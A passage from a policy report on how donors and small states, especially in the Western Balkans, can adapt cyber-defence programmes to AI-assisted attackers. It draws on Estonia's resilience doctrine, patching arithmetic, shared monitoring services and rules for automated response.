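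Among allies' agencies, ENISA is the most promising for the Balkans because it gained access to Mythos and took on work with candidate countries in the same year. It isn't public whether ENISA's terms let it use the model on those countries' networks. CISA had full access to Mythos Preview by mid-June, but the White House had not yet set clear rules for using it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

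Language probably matters less than one might expect, because server records look much the same across countries. It does matter for judging emails and for writing warnings that local officials can understand. Gorsky reports that imported tools perform poorly in Africa because developers trained them on other markets and languages, but that evidence concerns mobile payment fraud.

Some teams that could pass the vetting may not be able to afford the tools. Anthropic has set aside $15 million in credits for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for smaller ones (SC Media). Guam and American Samoa could therefore apply, but independent states such as Samoa and Tonga could not.

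### Vulnerabilities that nobody fixes

Finding vulnerabilities is becoming very cheap. AISI paid about $85 for one attempt on its simulated network. At that price, a CERT could test fifty institutions once a month for $51,000 a year, roughly the pay of one project analyst. Testing real networks could cost more or less than this, and would need Red Team Access. Staff at each institution would still have to fix the weaknesses that successful tests found.

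Albania's authority found Tirana's weak points without a frontier model, but the city ignored them, and a better tool would only have made the list longer. The list is also worth stealing because it shows an intruder where to start, and under most of these arrangements a foreign company would hold a copy.

Large companies also have trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October, six months into Glasswing, that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It had explained in June that the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching what the model found. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in its Firefox browser, but browsers update themselves and most municipal systems don't.

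Knowing about a vulnerability is useful even when there is no patch, if someone has the power to act. The institution can take the system off the internet, limit who may connect to it or watch it more closely. Any of these would have helped with the SharePoint server that Iranian hackers used to enter Albania's networks.

AI may help most with software written by a local contractor, because no foreign vendor will patch it. Anthropic's scanner proposes a fix for every vulnerability it finds, and a person has to approve each one. A ministry needs the source code to use the scanner, and the contractor may not have handed it over.

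### AI inside real CERTs

No national CERT appears to have published a comparison of its work before and after it adopted AI tools. Mosk's results concern software companies, and product descriptions explain what a tool is for but not how often it is right. AISI's check of its own systems comes closer to such a comparison, but AISI is a specialist body with some of the best AI testers in any government.

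A CERT could produce better evidence itself by running a tool alongside its analysts on the same alerts for three months. It should measure how long it takes for a person to see a serious alert and count how many real intrusions the tool dismisses. The count of dismissed intrusions matters more, because an analyst who trusts the tool will not check the alerts it dismisses.

A small country might not have a real intrusion in three months, so the CERT would also need to replay old ones. The published investigations of the 2022 attack give Albania unusually good material for this. A tester could rebuild the attackers' steps on a practice network and see in which month of the attack the tool raises an alarm. The tester would have to change the details, because a model may have been trained on the reports and could recognise the attack.

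## How should programmes change for AI-assisted attackers?

Donors should spend less on laws, courses and licences for their own sake, and more on helping governments patch servers, notice intruders, disconnect systems and restore services faster. Most of the ideas already exist. The fullest collection comes from Estonia, and parts of it would suit a country that has hardly begun building its cyber defences. Nobody has tested whether these changes reduce harm in a small state, so donors should run the first projects partly as experiments.

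### Why faster patching is not enough

Suppose every unpatched server has the same chance of being patched on any given day, and the mean delay is T days. The share still unpatched t days after a patch's release is then exp(−t/T). With a mean delay of 20 days, 22% of servers are still unpatched if attackers take 30 days to build an exploit, and 95% if they take one day. A government that cut its mean delay from 20 days to 2 would still have 61% of its servers unpatched after one day. Getting below 10% would require a mean delay of about ten hours, which few governments could manage without automatic updates.

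Many organisations are far slower. Moody's found a median of 87 days, which on the same assumption corresponds to a mean of about 126 days, with 79% of servers still vulnerable after a month.

Taking servers off the open internet helps however fast attackers work. For example, a government might have 80 servers that anyone on the internet can reach, 50 of which don't need to be. Attackers might have a working exploit one day after the patch is released, and then have a 5% chance of getting into each reachable server.

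| What the government does | Reachable servers still open after one day | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (mean delay of 20 days) | 76 | 98% |
| Cuts the mean delay to 2 days | 49 | 91% |
| Takes 50 servers off the internet | 29 | 77% |
| Does both | 18 | 60% |

Removing the 50 servers lowers the risk more than patching ten times as fast, and staff do most of the removal work only once. Even with both measures, a break-in is more likely than not, so the government also needs monitoring to catch an intruder before they move from the first server to others, and offline backups in case monitoring fails.

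The figures are invented, and the curve is more optimistic than real patching. Ministries tend to patch in monthly batches and forget a few servers. Staff who still need the 50 servers will also have to reach them through a remote-access system. Attackers often target such systems, so somebody has to patch it very quickly.

### What the usual components are still worth

Laws keep most of their value, because a CERT still needs a mandate to order a ministry offline. General duties to assess risk are less useful where the regulator has nobody to read the assessments. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), the Estonian doctrine, proposes a short list of mandatory controls for all regulated organisations, and legal authority for defenders to act within hours. Donors could fund the drafting of such rules much as they fund legal drafting now, but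 they would also have to help train inspectors. Malaysia has had help with both the law and its enforcement. An EU project advised on its 2024 Cyber Security Act, and in May 2026 NACSA, the national cybersecurity agency, arranged a three-day workshop with EU CyberNet on auditing critical sectors under the Act.

CERT staff still need to know how to preserve evidence, judge an alert and find the right person abroad. Courses in sorting alerts by hand are losing their value, since ordinary AI models can do much of that work. Analysts would gain more from practice in catching the models' mistakes. Public awareness campaigns need a bigger change, because advice to look for spelling errors is useless against a model that writes fluent Albanian. Raieste and colleagues propose teaching people, from school age, to check how a message reached them before they believe it. They also propose paying teachers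 to spend time inside the agencies they teach about.

Offline backups, storage for network records and physical security keys are the donated tools that stay useful longest. Lists of known malicious files are losing value because attackers can now rebuild their software quickly. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can let defenders find weaknesses, fix them and recover at machine speed, but it is written with the United States in mind. A CERT with ten staff should probably turn on automatic updates first, because they produce no reports for anyone to read. The Estonian paper adds that public bodies should buy AI tools as carefully as the systems those tools protect. It also recommends offering staff approved tools, because using an unapproved chatbot gives a ministry a supplier it did not choose.

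Exercises have become more valuable because confusion over roles does more damage when an attacker can wipe a network in one hour instead of eight. *Preparing for cyber crises before they occur* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes table-top exercises that UNIDIR held in eight Asia-Pacific countries to test crisis plans and clarify who does what. But a scenario that gives officials several days to confer is no longer realistic. A better one would start without warning at eleven on a Friday night and end when someone with the authority to disconnect a system had done so. Raieste and colleagues also want states to use their fallback procedures in live operations, on a published schedule. A customs office, for example, could clear lorries on paper for one morning a year.

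Regional centres remain useful for local training and meetings. Donors like regional work, and in October 2026 Australia's assistant foreign minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, said that countries must work together against increasingly sophisticated attacks (CNA, *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, 2026). But adding weeks of courses will achieve little if the same few people attend them. The Podgorica centre could do more by running a service that none of the six states can easily staff alone, such as overnight monitoring.

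### Estonia's six policies

Estonia suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007 and has defended itself against a much larger adversary ever since. Montenegro's government SOC is about two years old, roughly a tenth of that time.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs published the doctrine in June 2026 as a contribution to debate, not as law. Its ten authors include senior officials, a professor, two people from banks and two from Nortal, a software company that works for the public sector and could profit from some of the advice, such as modernising old government systems. The doctrine draws on Estonian experience and does not test its policies elsewhere. It assumes that some attacks will succeed, and aims for a country that keeps working and keeps its citizens' trust when they do.

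**Minimum viable state.** A government should first name in law the few functions that must never stop. A function qualifies only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something like life, public order or financial settlement, and no reduced service would be acceptable in the meantime. Examples are emergency lines, the population register and control of the electricity grid. Taxes and customs belong in a second tier, which can run badly for hours or days, and local-government back offices in a third. For each top-tier function, the government should keep a register of its dependencies, who supplies them, where each supplier is and what would replace them if the supply broke.

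A state just starting out could do this within months, and should do it before a donor buys anything. Few of the 1,225 services on Albania's online portal would make the list. The main difficulty is political, because every minister will want a place on it. The length of the list should therefore be capped. Contractors may also be reluctant to explain what their systems depend on.

The **trust backbone** is the small set of services that other systems rely on to verify people's identities and records: digital identity, signatures, official registers, data exchange, audit logs and secure hosting. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* recommends hardening these services far more than other systems and arranging them so that no single compromise brings down more than one layer. In 2017, a flaw in the chips of Estonian identity cards forced the government to suspend the certificates on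 about 750,000 cards. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove their identity.

No state could build all this in two years, and a partly built backbone may be worse than none if one shared login gives access to every ministry. A state that is just starting could still adopt two parts of it: a second way to log in that people use routinely, and a copy of its population, property and court registers kept in a friendly country under a treaty. Costa Rica's fuel company recovered quickly, in part because the country had copied important data to separate servers.

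**Enforceable baseline.** The Estonian paper proposes replacing self-assessment with independent audits for the most important systems. The regulator could also suspend an unsafe system, as an aviation authority grounds aircraft, or require a switch to a tested fallback. These powers would be temporary and subject to court review.

Tirana's case shows both the appeal and the risk of such a power. The city would have found a suspension order much harder to ignore than an email. But without a fallback, the order would have stopped some of the services that the attackers later stopped, although Albania would have chosen the date and kept its data intact. A new regulator should therefore start with a list short enough to check in an afternoon: updates within days, a second login check, offline backups and separate networks. Before it has many auditors, it can use purchasing to enforce the list,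 because the state is among the largest customers in any digital economy and can require all four measures in its next contract with an IT firm.

**Defence at machine speed** would give defenders a legal right to act immediately within the country, under conditions set in advance and with court review afterwards. It also calls for a live map of all government systems, the retirement of any system that nobody owns, and a cap, lowered each year, on how many internet-facing systems and privileged accounts each regulated organisation may keep. AI would contain minor incidents without waiting for a person.

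A state that is just starting out can adopt more of this doctrine than its name suggests. Allowing the duty officer to disconnect a ministry at night requires a page of law and no technology. Setting a cap requires only a count, and outside scans can supply much of it. The doctrine also calls for an official list of vulnerabilities under active attack, with binding deadlines for fixing them. CISA already publishes such a list, so a small state could adopt it and set its own deadlines. The map that updates itself from live traffic will have to come later.

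**National mobilisation.** The Estonian paper borrows the idea of total defence from the Nordic countries, which plan for soldiers, reservists and civilians to act as one force. It proposes planning for cyber specialists, volunteers, students and ordinary citizens in the same way, pooling the rarest skills across ministries, and publishing staff losses by role every year. A volunteer reserve would suit the Western Balkans unusually well, because some of the analysts whom donors trained now work in private companies at home. A government would need to vet and insure the volunteers, get their employers' consent in advance, and hold regular exercises so that they are ready for a crisis.

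Public bodies and essential operators would have to disclose serious incidents within 24 hours, using templates and an official channel that they had rehearsed with the press. Citizens could see which officials had looked at their personal data, as Estonians have been able to do since 2017. A standing team would answer false rumours, which Taiwanese ministries aim to do within about an hour.

The disclosure rule costs almost nothing and would have helped in 2022, when Homeland Justice was running polls on which Albanian documents to publish next. It also requires ministers to admit failure before they know the details, which most are reluctant to do. The rumour team is riskier where the government is the main source of pressure on journalists. In Serbia, a donor should support independent oversight of such a team before supporting the team.

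Raieste and colleagues want governments to read the six policies as one doctrine, and warn that adversaries will look for the gaps between them. A state with two years' experience cannot avoid leaving gaps. It could reasonably begin with four measures that need a minister's support more than a large budget: the list of vital functions, the duty officer's authority, the cap on exposed systems and the disclosure rule.

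### The Digital Cooperation Organization and UNIDIR

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is an intergovernmental body whose members include Cyprus, Ghana and Saudi Arabia. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) reports the conclusions about Cyprus from the DCO's September 2026 study. Organisations there must give an early warning of an incident within 6 hours, compared with 24 hours under NIS2, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The DCO praised the framework as relatively demanding but said the country must ensure its institutions can respond effectively as AI speeds up attacks.

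That is good advice for any government that has just copied NIS2. In Anthropic's cloud case, the criminal needed about three hours, so even a warning sent within six hours would have helped the next victim more than the first, and only if someone was on duty to read it.

The DCO's earlier work overlaps with Estonia's first two policies. In June, DCO (2026) recommended that states designate vital infrastructure in law, duplicate it, diversify suppliers, host data across borders with trusted partners, and prepare for disruption. The DCO's members are very different from the group that wrote the Estonian doctrine, so the overlap is mild evidence that these ideas do not depend on Estonia's circumstances. It is weaker evidence that the ideas work, since both groups could have drawn on the same literature.

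UNIDIR's work with Malaysia is closer to a conventional programme. UNIDIR (2026) describes a five-day, Canadian-funded course for officials from different national bodies, held in Putrajaya in April 2026. The officials worked through multi-stage table-top exercises on attacks against critical infrastructure and discussed the UN's voluntary norms, how international law applies, and responses ranging from diplomatic talks to retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats). Policy briefings covered AI alongside quantum computing. *UNIDIR and Malaysia join forces on AI and cybersecurity* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes a three-day workshop specifically on AI and cybersecurity that UNIDIR and NACSA held in November.

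AI went from a briefing topic to the subject of a separate workshop within seven months, which is quick for capacity building. Neither event was mainly technical. Such training helps a government decide whom to blame for an attack and how to respond, while Estonia's proposals concern the hours before anyone knows who attacked. Malaysia can use both the training and the proposals because it has a law, a national agency and sector regulators. The UN norms are less urgent for a state with no duty officer.

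### Services that states can share

The cheapest shared service is external scanning. The Shadowserver Foundation scans a country's internet addresses much as an attacker would and tells the national CERT, free of charge, which systems seem exposed. The CERT does not have to install anything or give anyone access to its networks. It does have to work out who owns each address and persuade the owner to act, and the scans miss weaknesses that are not visible from the internet. Even so, the UK government's reviewers linked such reports to faster fixes.

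A regional security operations centre (SOC) would cover the 128 hours a week when nobody is at work. Keeping one analyst on duty for those hours takes four or five people, so six states working separately would need 24 to 30. A shared desk with two analysts on duty would need eight to ten. At an assumed €45,000 each, nine analysts would cost €405,000 a year before software, or €67,500 per state, which is about a quarter of what Cyber Balkans spent on each.

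The desk should only issue warnings. Each state would keep the power to disconnect its own systems, and would need an official who can be reached at any hour. Serbia and Kosovo distrust each other, so Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia could start without them, as they did in the Rapid Response projects.

The EU already has its own emergency service, the Cybersecurity Reserve, through which trusted private companies help after significant or large-scale incidents. ENISA manages it, according to Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*. The Council of the EU admitted Ukraine on 15 June 2026. Moldova had joined earlier by a similar procedure (InternetUA's *Україну включили до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС* (2026)). Ukraine's parliament first had to ratify an agreement, which it did in the spring, and the EU then completed its own legal steps (ForUA's *Україна отримала доступ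 до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС для захисту від масштабних атак* (2026)).

No Western Balkan state appears to have access to the Reserve yet. The Cyber Solidarity Act, the 2025 EU law that created it, lets countries associated with the EU's Digital Europe funding programme use it if their agreements provide for this. Western Balkan states already take part in Digital Europe, so a government could ask for the same terms as Ukraine and put them to its parliament. A donor could pay for the legal work at a tiny fraction of the cost of a SOC.

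Access to the Reserve would mainly speed up recovery, because its companies will not arrive before a fast attacker has finished. If several countries were attacked at once, a small non-member could also have to wait behind EU members. Access would still be better than Montenegro's situation in 2022, when the government was looking for help in the middle of the crisis.

### Paying for shorter times

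Existing indices do not measure speed, and Oxford's new AI metric may not either, so donors could agree on a few measures of speed to track before, during and after every project.

| What to measure | How to collect it | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Days until 90% of exposed systems have an urgent patch | Outside scans, checked against ministries' records | Leave awkward systems out of the records |
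| Minutes until a person looks at a serious alert | A testing firm sets off a harmless alarm on an unannounced night | Tell the duty officer that a test is coming |
| Hours to restore a vital service | A timed rebuild from backups on spare machines | Choose the easiest service |

The first row uses the time for 90% of systems because an average can look good while one forgotten server stays open for a year. The restoration test should cover a function on the government's own list of vital functions, so that there is less room to choose an easy one.

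A donor could then tie some of its money to the results. In a five-year project worth €2 million, for example, it might hold back €100,000 for each of the three measures. It would pay half of each sum if the measured time had fallen by an agreed proportion when the project ended, and the other half if the improvement still held a year later. The final payment would give both the implementer and the ministry a reason to keep the trained staff.

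Under payment by results, implementers would prefer recipients that are easy to improve, and a CERT that missed its target because its analysts had left would lose money just when it needed to hire. Paying for improvement, regardless of the starting level, reduces the first problem, and making only a small share of funding depend on results limits the second. Donors would also need people who can write and manage such contracts. The UK government's reviewers recommended in 2024 that its Global Cyber Programme check its commercial skills and, if necessary, send staff on a three-day course.

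A first measurement, two or three years of work and a repeat measurement after the project closes take at least five years, which is too long for an annual budget. Cyber Balkans II, which lasts three years, could record the three times now and repeat the tests in 2030.

### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because much of what the example recommends is switching things off. Albania has 61 municipalities. A technician spending a week at each would need about 16 months and, at €45,000 a year, cost roughly €62,000, less than half of what the EU spent on software for Albania. Travel, management and repairs would add to this. Some repairs would be expensive, since a city running software its maker no longer supports may have to replace it.

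Automated response raises harder questions because it also acts on false alarms. Suppose a tool checks 2,000 government computers every day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If it disconnects whatever it flags, it will cut off two uncompromised machines a day, or about 700 a year, in a country that may suffer one serious intrusion in that time. Those disconnections are tolerable for office computers that a technician can reconnect in ten minutes, but on a hospital network one could kill someone.

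Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, suggest a way to decide when an automated defence system may act without a person's approval. The operator lists what the system may do alone, what it may never touch, how long each action lasts without approval, and what happens if the sensors fail. The system must call a person when its confidence falls below a set level, when the estimated risk rises above a set limit, or when the action would affect another organisation. It also keeps records detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct each decision. Their example is an invented scenario about an electricity grid, where isolating one substation could disturb a neighbouring country. They accept that fully autonomous systems remain largely conceptual.

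A Balkan ministry could write a modest version of these rules in a few pages. Between 4 p.m. and 8 a.m., the system would be allowed to lock accounts and disconnect office computers, but not to touch border control, payment or health systems. Every action would expire at 9 a.m. unless an analyst renewed it. Deciding who is liable for a mistake would take longer, because the person who approved the settings would have been off duty when the system acted.

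Some governments will also object to losing control. Staff on a shared night desk see its members' alerts, and the companies in the EU's Reserve see a victim's networks at their weakest. The Estonian paper raises the same concern and warns that a foreign supplier can withdraw a capability the state does not own, or change its price. It accepts outside suppliers if the state has audit and exit rights and a fallback that it has actually used. The condition seems fair, although small states will often lack the bargaining power to obtain those rights.

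The risk of abuse deserves as much attention. It would be dangerous to give the authorities that put spyware on activists' phones a live map of every system and the right to disconnect any of them immediately. A government could claim that a news site critical of it has been compromised and take the site offline. Donors should therefore support such powers only over the state's own networks and designated essential services, and only if a court can reverse an order within days.

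The lack of trial evidence is the most serious objection, and donors could do something about it fairly cheaply. The technician could not visit all 61 Albanian municipalities at once anyway, so a draw could decide which 30 came first. Outside scans could then show whether those 30 patched faster that year than the 31 still waiting. With so few municipalities, the trial would detect only a large effect, and it could not show whether attacks became rarer. But if the technician made no visible difference to patching, the visits probably would not have stopped many attacks.
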